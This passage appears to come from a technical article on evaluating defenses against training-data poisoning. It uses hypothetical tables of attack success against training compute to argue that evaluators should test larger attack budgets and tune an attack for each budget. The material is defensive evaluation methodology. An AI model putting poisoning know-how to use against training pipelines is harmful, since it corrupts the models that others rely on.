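The next table sketches attack compute curves for two hypothetical poisoning defenses. It measures compute in multiples of one victim training run, so a defense does not appear stronger merely because it makes each run slower.

| Training runs per target | No defense | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% | 10% |
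| 1,000 | 97% | 25% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 60% | 11% |

Defense A only delays the attack, while success against defense B barely rises after the second row. An evaluator who stopped at 100 runs would still choose A. If the cost of a training run halved every year, an attacker who can afford 1,000 runs today could afford 10,000 in a little over three years. Success against A would then rise from 25% to 60%, while success against B would stay at 11%.

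The acceptable slope therefore depends on how long the protection has to last. Suppose the victim worries about attackers with $10,000 and wants three years of protection. If attack costs halve every year, the evaluator should test attacks that cost $80,000 today. A reasonable standard would require the upper confidence limit on the success rate at that budget to stay below what the victim can tolerate, and the last tenfold increase in compute to add no more than two or three percentage points. The limit of two or three points is a judgment, and a bank might want a stricter one than a photo app.

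A flat curve can also come from an attack that has stopped improving, so the evaluator should plot the best result from several attacks at each budget. The evaluator should also tune the attacks separately for each budget. Zloczower and colleagues point out that their early measurements come from a learning-rate schedule designed for the full run, so those measurements don't show how little training a well-planned short attack would need.

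Measuring a curve doesn't have to take more compute than running one large attack. An evaluator could attack 100 targets with 10 training runs each, the same 100 with 100 runs each, and 20 of them with 1,000 runs each. If a defended run takes ten minutes, these 31,000 runs would take 215 GPU-days, slightly less than the 222-GPU-day attack on ten targets. However, the curve would stop at 1,000 runs per target, compared with 3,200 in that attack, and its last point would be imprecise with only 20 targets.
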